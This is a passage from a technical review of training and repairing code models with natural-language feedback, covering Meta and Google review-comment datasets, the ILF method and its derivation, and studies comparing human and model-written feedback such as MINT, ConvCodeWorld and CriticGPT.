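An author may revise a line for reasons unrelated to the comment, and many comments are questions or remarks that no revision could address. Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, mined 5,000 pairs of a comment and the author's later patch at Meta, all from changes that had passed the company's automated checks. Two experts judged whether each comment called for a code change, whether it was clear and whether the patch made the requested change. Only 2,900 pairs passed this review. The proportion on GitHub could be quite different, but it seems unlikely that most inferred triples are clean.

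Checking the pairs was slow. Meta employed an average of seven contract workers for 14 weeks to enlarge the human-labelled set to 18,000 pairs, or fewer than 200 per worker per week. The team then trained a small model on 7,500 of these labels to separate good pairs from bad ones. Its labels matched the human labels 79% of the time on a separate sample, and the team used it to add another 46,000 pairs in less than a day.

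*Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning* (Frömmgen, Austin and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter used at Google that takes less effort. Developers whose code is under review can accept a comment by clicking a button that posts the reply "Done." Training only on comments whose only reply was this one raised the model's recall by more than 20%. Recall here is the share of all comments for which the model produced a correct edit with enough confidence to show it.

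The three projects differ in how they measured success.

| System | Review examples | Offline result | Result in daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeReviewer, 2022 | About 150,000 for fine-tuning | Matched the developer's revision exactly in 30.32% of cases | Not deployed in the study |
| Google, 2023–24 | About 60 million in earlier, broader training | Offered an edit for 52% of comments, with a target of half being correct | Authors applied edits for 7.5% of all human comments |
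| Meta, 2025 | 64,000 for fine-tuning | Matched the developer's file exactly in 67.96% of 206 cases | Authors applied patches for 19.75% of actionable comments |

The offline scores are not comparable because Meta tested on comments that senior engineers had selected for quality. The rates in daily use also have different denominators. Google counted every comment by a human reviewer, while Meta counted only comments that a model had classified as requiring a code change.

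At both companies, offline results were far higher than the rate of use in practice. Google's 52% comes from *Resolving code review comments with ML* (Frömmgen and Kharatyan, 2023). For the later version of the tool, Frömmgen and colleagues tracked comments from arrival to applied edit. For every 100 comments, the model made a confident suggestion for 49, and reviewers approved 33 of those suggestions before the code's author saw them. Authors opened about 11 in full and applied 7 or 8. An unapplied suggestion may still be correct, since an author may fix a typo faster by hand or have already changed the code.

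Maddila and colleagues also compared models in daily use. Code authors applied 10.5% of patches for actionable comments when GPT-4o wrote them, 16.1% after Meta fine-tuned a Llama model on the 2,900 expert-checked pairs, and 19.75% after it used all 64,000. This suggests that review data is useful for training, but Meta introduced the models one after another between late 2024 and March 2025, so other changes in that period could have contributed. Meta had also given the fine-tuned models extra training on its internal code.

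In a randomized trial at Meta, reviewers who could see the AI patches spent 6.7% longer looking at each change, because they felt responsible for checking the patches as well. Acceptance rates do not capture this extra time. Meta then hid the patches from reviewers unless they asked to see them. A second trial found no significant slowdown, and authors accepted patches about as often as before.

### Developers' corrections to coding assistants

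People also give feedback when they correct an assistant's work. Frömmgen and colleagues at Google had hoped to learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but developers rarely clicked thumbs-up, even on edits they applied. A thumbs-down could mean either that the reviewer's comment was unhelpful or that the suggested edit was. Developers' rewrites were more useful. When a developer changed a suggested edit, the team added the comment and the rewritten version to the training data.

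Coding agents generate much longer records of this kind. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 38,241 conversations between people and OpenHands agents. They divided these into 151,837 segments, each starting with a user's request and ending when the agent finishes its work. The user's next message often contains a correction, but few segments have a clear outcome. The researchers could link only 6% to a proposed change that was merged or rejected, and for 4% they could measure how much of the agent's code survived into the final version. Even these outcomes are unreliable, because users sometimes repair an agent's code themselves before merging it.

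To make use of the other segments, the researchers had o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, label each one for up to 24 features. Some features describe the agent's behaviour, such as skipping tests, and others describe the user's next message, including whether it corrects the agent, expresses frustration or asks to undo a change. The labels have some connection with real outcomes. The success rate, measured by surviving code, was 13 percentage points lower after a user asked to remove or revert something.

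Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict these labels along with the outcome. The model, which they call a critic, scores an agent's work but does not write feedback. The labels leave out much of what the user wrote. For example, if a user tells the agent that it edited the wrong file, the label records that the user corrected the agent, but not which file was wrong. The method is therefore better suited to ranking attempts than to teaching a model how to fix them.

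### Choosing a source

Annotators who follow Chen and colleagues' protocol start from programs that have failed a test, so their feedback can't reveal bugs that the tests miss. Code reviewers comment on anything they notice, including confusing names, missing documentation and slow code. In an example from Meta, a reviewer asked for a check that a key exists in a dictionary, and GPT-4o wrote a patch that worked but used an outdated, slower function. The patch would pass a test of its result, but Meta's engineers would want the modern function.

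Conversations with agents can reveal other failures, such as a misunderstood request or an unwanted change. When Wang and colleagues trained critics only on benchmark tasks, where tests determine success, the critics did no better than chance at predicting how real users' code would fare. This is good evidence that users' reactions contain information that test results lack, although the outcomes are noisy.

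Tests cannot confirm such feedback either. Chen and colleagues could discard any repair that failed, but tests cannot show whether a variable name is well chosen. The offline scores for CodeReviewer and Meta's models instead measure whether the model's code matches the developer's, so an equally good revision counts as wrong if it differs in any detail. Review comments are therefore most useful where mistakes in them are hardest to detect. For a small experiment on code that must pass tests, paid feedback is probably still worth its price, because researchers can check every comment. A company that wants a model to follow its own conventions would do better to start from its existing reviews and budget for checking them.

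Access to the data also differs. Chen and colleagues published their annotations, and SPLASH, which came from anonymous crowd workers, has a licence that allows reuse. Li and colleagues kept only GitHub projects whose licences permit redistribution. Such a licence allows the data to be shared, but it doesn't establish that each reviewer agreed to let a model train on their comments. Meta did not release its pairs because they contain internal discussions, so outside researchers cannot check how clean the 64,000 examples are.

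## Fine-tuning on repairs guided by human feedback

Chen and colleagues wanted to improve the programs that a model writes before it receives any comments, so they paid people to comment on its programs. Their method, imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), uses the comments only to produce training data.

*Imitation learning from Language Feedback*, an online summary of the work, contrasts ILF with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually trains a model on people's choices of the better of two outputs. The researchers describe such choices as low-resolution information. Unlike a choice, a comment can explain why one program is better than another.

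### The procedure

One round of ILF has five steps:

1. The policy writes programs for a set of tasks. A computer runs the tests and keeps the programs that fail.
2. People write feedback on the failing programs.
3. A repair model reads each task, failing program and comment, and writes repairs.
4. The computer runs the tests again and discards every repair that fails.
5. The researchers fine-tune the policy on each task paired with its accepted repair, leaving out the failing program and the feedback.

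For the program that sums the three smallest positive numbers, the training example is the task description followed by the function with its new filtering line. Training on this example is meant to make the policy more likely to write such a filter without feedback, including in other tasks that concern only positive numbers.

Any model that can follow feedback could serve as the repair model. The policy in the experiment, CodeGen-Mono 6.1B, followed feedback poorly at first, so Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a second copy of it to make the repairs. That fine-tuning required some human-written repairs, although the algorithm itself requires only feedback from people. Researchers can repeat the cycle by collecting new feedback on the improved policy's remaining failures, but the code experiment used only one round.

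### Deriving the objective

Chen and colleagues justify the procedure by starting from an ideal model. Let R(y, x) be 1 if program y passes the tests for task x, and 0 if it fails. The ideal model would write programs with the probabilities

$$\pi^*_x(y) \propto \exp\big(\beta R(y, x)\big)$$

where β sets how strongly this target distribution favours programs that pass. Suppose only four programs were possible and one of them passed. With β = 0, each would have a probability of 25%. With β = 3, the passing program would have a weight of e³, or about 20.1, and the others a weight of 1 each, so its probability would be 20.1/23.1, or 87%. As β grows without limit, the passing programs share all the probability equally.

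The aim is to bring the policy as close as possible to this target, averaged over tasks:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*_x \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Writing out the KL divergence gives one sum that contains only the target and another that contains the policy. Training cannot change the first sum, so it is enough to minimize the second:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y \pi^*_x(y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

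This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss applied to programs from the target distribution. But nobody can sample from that distribution, because doing so would require a ready source of correct programs for tasks the model fails.

Importance sampling gets around this. The researchers take samples from a different distribution, the proposal q, and correct for the difference with a weight:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y q_x(y)\,\frac{\pi^*_x(y)}{q_x(y)}\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

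The two copies of q cancel, so the loss has the same value as before, but a computer can now estimate it by averaging over samples from q. The estimate is less noisy when q resembles the target. Feedback enters the derivation here, as a way of building a good q:

$$q_x(y_1) \propto \sum_{y_0,\, f} \pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)\;\mathbf{1}[R(y_0, x) = 0]\;p(f \mid x, y_0)\;\pi_\psi(y_1 \mid x, y_0, f)\;\mathbf{1}[R(y_1, x) = 1]$$

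The factors follow the first four steps of the procedure. The policy writes a program y₀, and the bold **1** equals 1 if that program fails and 0 otherwise. A person writes feedback f with probability p, and the repair model π_ψ turns it into a repair y₁. The last factor removes repairs that fail. The sum covers every failing program and every piece of feedback that could have led to the same repair.

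### Equal weights

The fraction π\*/q is the importance weight of a repair. Suppose the summing program had only two correct repairs, one with a filtering line and one with a loop, and the procedure produced the first in 90% of cases. The target gives each repair a probability of 0.5. The common repair would have a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and the rare one a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. These weights would cancel the procedure's bias toward the filtering line.

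The algorithm that Chen and colleagues ran omits these weights, since calculating q would mean adding up the probabilities of every comment a person might write. It fine-tunes on all accepted repairs equally, and in the experiment the researchers picked one correct repair per task at random. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024), a journal paper that combines the code experiment with one on summaries, treats q as roughly constant across repairs because the human feedback is of high quality, and lets β grow until only the best repair for each task counts.

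This assumption is unlikely to hold exactly. Good feedback makes a repair more likely to pass, but the repair model will still write some correct programs far more often than others. With equal weights, the loss is lowest when the policy matches q, so in the example it would learn to write the filtering line 90% of the time. This does little harm if the only goal is to pass tests, because both repairs pass, but it works against the stated goal of sampling a diverse set of good programs.

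The derivation also gives no reason to prefer feedback to other sources of correct programs. q could also come from solutions that people write from scratch, or from sampling the policy until it succeeds. According to the journal paper, feedback "simply allows us easier access to these refinements", so the argument for ILF is practical. On tasks the policy almost never solves, further sampling yields few correct programs, and comments may cost less than solutions.

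### The experiment on CodeGen-Mono

Chen and colleagues divided MBPP by task number. They trained the repair model on 44 tasks numbered from 111 to 310, then had it repair failing programs for another 128 tasks numbered from 311 to 974. The policy had failed all 30 attempts at each task in both groups. The test set contained the 100 tasks numbered from 11 to 110, including those the policy could already solve.

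After training on 44 examples, the repair model had a pass@1 of 19% and a pass@10 of 47% on the 128 tasks. For 61% of the tasks, at least one of its 30 repairs passed. Before this training, its pass@1 with human feedback was 2.0%.

The paper compares the 61% with a score of 0% for the original policy, which exaggerates the contrast because the researchers chose tasks that policy had failed to solve. If a policy has a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt, there is a 55% chance that it fails 30 times in a row, and then a 45% chance that it succeeds at least once in the next 30. Some of the 61% might therefore have come from the extra attempts alone. Extra attempts cannot explain a pass@1 of 19%, however, because a task with that success rate would almost never go unsolved in 30 attempts.

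The 61% corresponds to 78 tasks, and the researchers trained the policy only on one accepted repair for each. For comparison, they trained other copies of the policy on the same 78 tasks, using either MBPP's reference programs or the annotators' own repairs.

| Training data for the policy | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP reference programs | 22% | 63% |
| Human-written repairs | 33% | 68% |
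| Repairs from the repair model (ILF) | 36% | 68% |

ILF also beat versions in which a language model wrote both the feedback and the repairs. The abstract of the 2023 paper reports a 10-point gain for ILF over the untrained policy. The journal abstract instead gives an improvement from 22% to 36%, where 22% is the score after training on reference programs. The model scored 26% before any training.

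### How firm the differences are

A test set of 100 tasks allows only rough comparisons. For a pass rate of 36%, the standard error is about √(0.36 × 0.64/100), or 4.8 percentage points. This is an upper estimate, because the researchers averaged results over 30 programs per task. If they had tested ILF and fine-tuning on human-written repairs using separate sets of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be nearly 7 points, more than twice the observed gap of 3.

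Both models faced the same tasks, though, and a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Comparing them task by task would remove much of the error, but the paper does not give per-task scores. If the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points. The gap between ILF and human-written repairs would then be one standard error, well within chance, while the 10-point gain over the untrained policy would be more than three standard errors.

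It is therefore reasonable to conclude that ILF improved this model, but not that its repairs were better training data than human ones. Even the first conclusion is somewhat uncertain, because two training runs on 78 examples can produce noticeably different models and the paper reports one score for each method.

The researchers tuned the training settings separately for each alternative, but for ILF they reused the settings that had worked best with reference programs. Better settings might have raised its score. Other parts of the setup favoured ILF. Annotators had written repairs for all 128 tasks, but the policy trained on human repairs was given only 78 of them, and a team that had already paid for the repairs would use them all. ILF also benefited indirectly from the 44 human repairs used to train the repair model.

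Using the same 78 tasks makes sense for comparing how much each kind of program improves the model per example. Deciding how to spend a budget requires a comparison that also counts the comments that led to no correct repair.

Another useful control would have been to fine-tune the untrained policy on its own correct programs. This would have taken very little extra work, because the policy had already solved 67% of all MBPP tasks at least once in 30 attempts. Some of the 10-point gain may come from practice with the format of MBPP tasks, and this control would have measured how much.

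### Why reference programs helped less

It is surprising that correct, human-written reference programs did not help. Chen and colleagues suggest that these programs were too unlike the policy's own code, and they tested this using perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. For a program with T tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(t)\right)$$

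where p(t) is the probability that the model gives to token t after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

The untrained policy's perplexities were broadly similar for all three kinds of program, but more of the reference programs had a perplexity of 100 or higher. A repair starts from the policy's own code and usually keeps its variable names and structure, so Chen and colleagues reason that the policy can learn from it with smaller changes to its weights. The good result for human-written repairs fits this account, since the annotators had instructions to change as little as possible.

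The account is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Removing the high-perplexity reference programs and training again would test it more directly. It is also unclear how much there is to explain, since training on reference programs lowered pass@1 by 4 points and raised pass@10 by 4, and both changes could be noise. Fine-tuning on part of MBPP did help in Austin and colleagues' 2021 experiments, so reference programs can work as training data.

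In the journal version, Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the trained repair model with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, prompted with two worked examples and the same human feedback. Training on the resulting repairs gave a pass@1 of 34% with GPT-3.5 and 32% with GPT-4, so ILF doesn't need a specially trained repair model. GPT-4 is much better at programming than CodeGen, yet its repairs were no better for training. This would be expected if similarity to the policy's own code matters, but the differences are again too small to establish that.

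### Feedback on several bugs

The repair model succeeded less often when the feedback covered more bugs. A sample of 50 human comments covered an average of 1.8 bugs each. Chen and colleagues propose splitting long feedback into steps and having the repair model handle one at a time. They cite earlier work in which CodeGen models followed instructions better when the instructions came over several turns.

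However, a program with four bugs is harder to repair than a program with one, no matter how good the feedback is. The trend could reflect the difficulty of the programs rather than the repair model's ability to follow long comments. Giving the model the same feedback all at once and then in steps would separate the two explanations.

The annotation process already favoured small bugs, and the repair model then failed more often on programs with several bugs, which further narrowed the range of bugs in the 78 training examples.

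### The same method on summaries

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) tried ILF on summaries of Reddit posts. They had far more data, with human feedback on 5,000 summaries, but no tests to check the revisions. A language model wrote five revisions of each summary, and the researchers asked it whether each one incorporated the feedback. They added the revision that got the most confident "yes" to the training set.

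Using the model to select a revision was a weak substitute for tests. Human evaluators ranked its selection above a random revision 56% of the time. Choosing the longest revision did better, at 65%.

The evaluators also compared each trained model's summaries with human-written ones. They preferred the model's summary 31.3% of the time after ILF, 28.9% after training on human-written summaries and 27.3% after training on the original, unrevised summaries. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points. As with code, ILF did slightly better than training on human work, but the difference could be due to chance. It is mildly encouraging that the two experiments agree, though neither is conclusive.

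The summarization experiment includes a kind of control that the code experiment lacks, training on the original summaries without feedback. The model that wrote those summaries scored 22.5%. Training GPT-3 on them gave 27.3%, and ILF scored another 4 points higher, so more than half of the apparent gain over the original summaries did not come from feedback. Asking for a better summary without giving feedback also helped. Evaluators preferred these revisions to the originals 59.4% of the time, compared with 63.9% for revisions that used feedback.

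Scheurer and colleagues' summarization results complicate the perplexity explanation. The revised summaries had lower perplexity under GPT-3 than the human-written ones, just as repairs had lower perplexity under CodeGen than some reference programs. By the code paper's reasoning, training on the revisions should have changed the model less, but the KL divergence between GPT-3 before and after training was largest for ILF. Scheurer and colleagues had expected the opposite, and they suggest that the larger change may partly explain why ILF did better. Low-perplexity data may still be easier to learn from, but apparently not because it changes the model less.

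Scheurer and colleagues also tested how well models of different sizes follow feedback, using the simple task of removing specified words from a sentence. The 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the 6.7-billion-parameter version. This is consistent with the poor repairs that CodeGen, which is similar in size to the smaller version, wrote before fine-tuning.

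ILF worked best when combined with learning from human preferences. The researchers trained a second model on people's choices between pairs of summaries and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the ILF model. Evaluators found these about as good as human-written summaries, preferring them 50.8% of the time.

### An earlier result with a code model

Chen and colleagues report that one earlier method did not measurably improve a code model more than prompting alone. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers converse with a model and choose the better of two responses at each turn, then trained the model on these choices. Chen and colleagues count this as learning from language feedback because what the crowdworkers wrote in the conversations drew out new responses for them to rank.

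Bai and colleagues' own summary sounds more positive. When they applied the training to models already fine-tuned on code, programming scores rose, presumably because the models became better at following instructions. Both descriptions can be correct if a good prompt produces the same improvement.

This is not strong evidence against ILF, because the crowdworkers did not diagnose failed programs and the model trained on their rankings rather than on repairs that had passed tests. But the result suggests that the ILF experiment should also have tested the untrained policy with worked examples in the prompt. The policy's 26% came from prompts without examples, and adding a few might have recovered part of the 10-point gain without training.

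### What later work kept

In 2026, Hübotter and colleagues tested a method closely related to ILF, but without human annotators, as a baseline for their own. The policy was Qwen3-8B, and the same model with feedback in its prompt, called the self-teacher, replaced the repair model. The feedback was execution output and, when another of the policy's attempts at the same problem had passed, that correct program. The researchers then fine-tuned the policy on the self-teacher's successful programs.

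The old recipe raised accuracy on version 6 of LiveCodeBench from 27.9% to 42.7%. GRPO, which learns only from whether programs pass, reached 41.2%, so the old recipe was competitive with standard reinforcement learning on a much stronger model than CodeGen. The researchers' own method, which trains the policy on its own attempts through self-distillation, reached 48.8%.

The 14.8-point gain is not comparable to ILF's 10-point gain. Hübotter and colleagues appear to have trained and scored their model on the same 131 contest problems, holding back half of the tests for scoring. Chen and colleagues scored theirs on new tasks.

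The 2026 experiment also measured side effects that the ILF code experiment did not. Fine-tuning on the self-teacher's programs lowered the average score on tests of other abilities from 43.5 to 41.4, slightly more than GRPO or self-distillation did. The score for creative writing fell from 13.7 to 8.9. The method also generated twice as many programs as self-distillation for the same number of training steps, because both the policy and the self-teacher had to write them.

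Hübotter and colleagues kept the test filter and still trained the policy to work without the feedback. They dropped the separate repair model, which the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 results had already shown to be optional, and replaced human comments with automatically collected information. Chen and colleagues had expected people to become less necessary, predicting in 2023 that the gap between human and model-written feedback would narrow as language models improved.

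## Human-written and model-written feedback compared

When researchers replace human annotators with a model, the model may misdiagnose the bug, the repair model may be unable to use the diagnosis, or training on the repairs may fail to improve the policy's first attempts. Any of these failures can happen without the others. For example, a capable repair model sometimes fixes the program despite a wrong diagnosis, while a weak one may be unable to use an accurate diagnosis. Most comparisons of human and model feedback measure only one or two of the three steps (diagnosis, repair and training), which helps explain why their results appear to conflict.

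### Removing people from ILF

Chen and colleagues extended the comparison to training. They ran a version of ILF in which InstructGPT, an early GPT-3.5 model, wrote both the feedback and the repairs, given one or two worked examples. They then fine-tuned CodeGen on the repairs and tested it on the same 100 tasks.

| Feedback | Repairs | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | None | 26% | 59% |
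| InstructGPT, one example | InstructGPT | 19% | 55% |
| InstructGPT, two examples | InstructGPT | 25% | 59% |
| People | Trained repair model | 36% | 68% |

Neither InstructGPT version beat the untrained policy. Both scored far enough below ILF that the small test set is unlikely to explain the gap, although each score comes from a single training run.

The researchers also tested whether more model feedback could make up for its lower quality. They used InstructGPT on 50, 100 and 200 tasks, and the scores rose modestly but stayed below ILF's. Model feedback is attractive mainly because it costs so little, but this experiment hardly tests that advantage. Even 200 tasks was only slightly more than the 172 for which ILF had used human comments, and MBPP had too few failed tasks for a much larger test.

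The researchers compared 50 comments from each source. The human comments addressed an average of 1.8 bugs, compared with 1.1 for InstructGPT's. Across the full sets, human comments were also longer, averaging 69 words against 24. InstructGPT found nothing to fix in 14% of its comments and wrote remarks such as "Great job!", even though every program had failed its tests. The researchers judged 8% of InstructGPT's comments irrelevant, but none of the human ones.

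These differences make it plausible that poor feedback caused the poor scores, but the experiment changed both the source of the feedback and the model that repaired the code. InstructGPT's repairs were often correct even when its feedback was wrong. The journal version partly controls for this change, since repairs that a GPT-3.5 model wrote from human feedback trained the policy about as well as ILF's own repairs. If that model was no better at repairing code than InstructGPT, most of the drop in scores came from the feedback.

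Wrong feedback can harm training even when tests remove the repairs that fail, because it leaves fewer tasks with a passing repair. A repair model that ignores the feedback may also write a new program in its own style instead of correcting the policy's, and Chen and colleagues suspected that the policy learns less from unfamiliar code.

### Programmers against GPT-4

Olausson and colleagues varied only who wrote the feedback. They took 40 APPS programs that GPT-4 had written and that had failed their tests, and asked 16 programmers to explain the faults. Two people commented on each program, giving 80 pieces of human feedback to compare with 80 from GPT-4. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each piece. The table shows how often the repairs passed. The number of programs at each difficulty level can be inferred from the paper's averages.

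| Difficulty | Programs | Human feedback | GPT-4 feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 28 | 62.2% | 42.6% |
| Interview | 6 | 45.7% | 19.3% |
| Competition | 6 | 14.7% | 3.7% |
| All | 40 | 52.6% | 33.3% |

Repairs succeeded 1.58 times as often with human feedback as with GPT-4's overall, and four times as often on competition problems. The researchers conclude that GPT-4's explanations fall further behind human ones as tasks get harder, but the evidence is weak because it comes from very few programs. At competition level, 44 of 300 repairs succeeded with human feedback and 11 of 300 with GPT-4's. Each program contributed 50 repairs per condition, so a single program could account for the whole difference.

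The researchers also read all 160 explanations quickly and judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 plainly wrong, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. A rough calculation suggests that this could explain most of the gap in repairs. If wrong feedback never led to a working repair, GPT-4's other 48 explanations would have succeeded 33.3/0.6, or about 56% of the time, and the remaining 73 human explanations 52.6/0.9125, or about 58% of the time. The assumption is too strong, since some repairs pass despite bad advice. Hard programs also tend to get both wrong explanations and failed repairs, so part of the gap that this calculation attributes to accuracy may be due to difficulty.

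Olausson and colleagues offer two further reasons for the human advantage. First, people more readily suggest large changes, such as replacing the algorithm. They did so in 23 explanations, compared with 18 of GPT-4's, but among explanations that seemed correct the proportions were nearly equal, at 29% and 27%. Second, people admit uncertainty. Seven human explanations used phrases such as "it appears", and none of GPT-4's did. A repair model might sensibly give less weight to hesitant advice, but seven explanations can't have contributed much to the overall result. Copied code is also unlikely to account for the advantage, because only two human explanations contained any.

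The choice of programs matters more. All of them were incorrect programs written by GPT-4, which had probably misunderstood the task in many cases. The experiment is therefore a fair test of self-repair, but testing whether people diagnose code better than GPT-4 in general would also require programs written by people or other models.

The study didn't record how long people took. Participants were told to spend about an hour in total and received a $15 gift card, or roughly 12 minutes and $3 per piece of feedback. This is much cheaper than Chen and colleagues' annotations, although those also included repairs.

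### Feedback from a stronger model

If GPT-4 fails to diagnose its own mistakes because it repeats the misunderstanding that caused them, feedback from a stronger model might help a weaker one as much as feedback from a person. Olausson and colleagues tested this with weaker repair models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote explanations for Code Llama, a smaller open model, and GPT-4 wrote them for GPT-3.5. Each failing program got one explanation and one repair.

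On APPS, Code Llama and GPT-3.5 mostly matched or trailed the resampling baseline when they explained their own mistakes, but beat it when the stronger model wrote the explanations. On HumanEval, Code Llama gained more from GPT-4's explanations than from GPT-3.5's. So the explanations didn't have to come from a human, but they did have to come from a model that was better than the repair model in some way. The practical value is less clear, because anyone who can use GPT-4 to write the explanation could also use it to write the program.

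*MINT* (2023) compared human and GPT-4 feedback directly and found no advantage for human feedback. Its benchmark consists of mathematics, coding and simulated household tasks that a model works on over several turns. GPT-3.5 solved 32.7% of tasks after a turn of human feedback and 33.6% after a turn of GPT-4 feedback. Human judges rated 54.9% of GPT-4's comments as more helpful than the human ones and 36.3% as equally helpful.

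In *MINT*, GPT-4 commented on a weaker model's work, whereas in the APPS study it had to explain its own failures. That difference may account for the conflicting results, though the tasks also differed, and many of those in *MINT* involved no programming. When GPT-4 gave itself feedback in *MINT*, its success rate on the coding tasks fell from 59.6% to 56.6%.

The best problem solver doesn't always write the best feedback. *MINT* also compared seven feedback models, each helping the same GPT-3.5 model. GPT-4 raised its success rate by 15.2 points. A version of GPT-3.5 with a longer context window, which solved slightly more tasks than the model it was helping, lowered the rate by 10.4 points. An instruction-trained Code Llama had a success rate 19.1 points below GPT-3.5's, yet its feedback raised GPT-3.5's rate by 3.2 points. A developer therefore needs to test a feedback model on repairs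 rather than choose one from its coding scores alone.

### Showing the writer the solution

*FeedbackEval* provides a more controlled test of whether the feedback writer needs to see the correct program. GPT-4o-mini wrote two kinds of feedback on the same faulty programs, one without the correct program and one with it. Five other models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, then used the feedback to repair the programs. The table gives the average success rates.

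| What the repair models received | Repairs that passed |
|---|---|
| Feedback written without the solution | 48.8% |
| A notice that the code is wrong | 53.1% |
| Test results | 57.9% |
| Feedback written with the solution | 62.9% |

When GPT-4o-mini couldn't see the solution, its feedback was worse than no feedback, probably because it was often weaker than the models it advised. A wrong diagnosis could mislead a repair model that would have found the bug unaided. Access to the solution added 14.1 points. The same model wrote the feedback in both cases, so its earlier problem must have been finding the bug rather than explaining it. However, some of the gain could come from answer leakage, since a model that sees the correct program can describe it in its feedback.

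The benchmark's first version, from April 2025, labelled GPT-4o-mini's unaided comments "human feedback". The benchmark later renamed them, but *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* kept the old label when it repeated part of the experiment in 2026. GPT-4o repaired 50.2% of programs with this mislabelled feedback, 57.5% with a bare notice and 60.4% with test results. The three kinds of feedback ranked in the same order for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. No person wrote any of the "human feedback", but a reader who saw only the labels would conclude that human feedback is the least useful kind.

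### Simulated novices and experts

*ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested how written feedback combines with execution output. It gave 21 models 1,140 Python problems, with up to ten rounds of feedback per problem. GPT-4o wrote the feedback as either a novice, who mainly restates the error messages and may add a guess, or an expert, who compares the failing program with the correct one. The table shows the percentage of problems that five of the 21 models solved. The first results column is for a single attempt, and the others allow ten rounds.

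| Repair model | No feedback | Full test results | Test results and novice | Expert only | Test results and expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.0 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 89.7 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4o | 50.8 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.4 | 40.0 | 51.8 | 80.9 | 83.7 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 32.0 | 45.3 | 54.3 | 75.9 | 57.1 |
| Code Llama 7B | 21.8 | 23.0 | 30.5 | 61.7 | 55.2 |

Novice feedback added only 2 points for GPT-4 and GPT-4o but 11.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The stronger models could already interpret the test results, while the smaller one benefited from having them explained in words. In one of the prompt's examples, the novice repeats a failed assertion and then notes that the list is in descending order instead of ascending, which is clear from the message but which a small model may not infer.

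A low repair rate can reflect the limits of the model using the feedback rather than those of the feedback's writer. Adding test results to expert feedback lowered Qwen1.5 32B's score by nearly 19 points, and Code Llama 7B also got worse. Han and colleagues suspect that several kinds of feedback at once distract smaller models. Training on one kind of feedback can also make a model worse at using another. ReflectionCoder-DS-33B, a model trained to repair code from test results and novice-style comments, solved 81.4% of problems with expert feedback, while the model it started from solved 85.4%.

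The expert scores are weak evidence of how well a human expert or an unaided model would do, because the writer saw the correct program. The researchers checked whether the feedback leaked the answer. After one round, GPT-4 solved 97.9% of problems when given the correct program itself and 70.0% when given expert feedback, so the feedback wasn't simply a copy of the program. The phrase "ground truth code", which came from the writer's instructions, appeared in 2.5% of GPT-4o's feedback, and only 0.1% of the comments included corrected code.

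These checks rule out only the most obvious leakage, and over ten rounds the feedback writer can point out one difference after another. The results suggest that much of the knowledge came from the feedback writer. Without feedback, GPT-4o solved 50.8% of the problems and Llama 3.1 8B solved 31.4%, but with expert feedback alone their scores were less than two percentage points apart.

In a small comparison by Han and colleagues, two evaluators rated as helpful 55% of the simulated expert's comments and 35% of the comments real users wrote in conversations with ChatGPT. Those users hadn't seen a correct solution and weren't necessarily programmers, so the comparison is with ordinary users, not experts.

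### CriticGPT and human reviewers

Reviewing code was harder for people when they weren't told it was wrong. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared human reviewers with CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that OpenAI trained to criticize code. The reviewers came from the group of contractors who helped train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review.

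Other contractors then compared four critiques of the same program without knowing who had written them, using a description of a known bug to help them judge. They preferred the model's critique to the human one in 63% of cases involving ChatGPT's own mistakes. For bugs that contractors had deliberately inserted, they preferred model critiques more than 80% of the time. Even ChatGPT without the special training caught many more inserted bugs than the human reviewers.

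The natural mistakes favour human reviewers, because someone had already caught each one during ordinary ChatGPT training, which removed the errors that people tend to miss. The inserted bugs favour CriticGPT in that they resembled most of its training data, but contractors were told to insert bugs that an earlier critic missed at least one time in three. The 63% figure is probably the better guide to mistakes that models actually make.

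McAleese and colleagues attribute the human reviewers' results mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and last to the difficulty of the bugs. This helps reconcile their findings with those of Olausson and colleagues, whose participants knew that every program had failed and were asked to explain one failure. Checking many possibilities, which takes a model little time, helps more in finding unknown bugs than in explaining a known failure.

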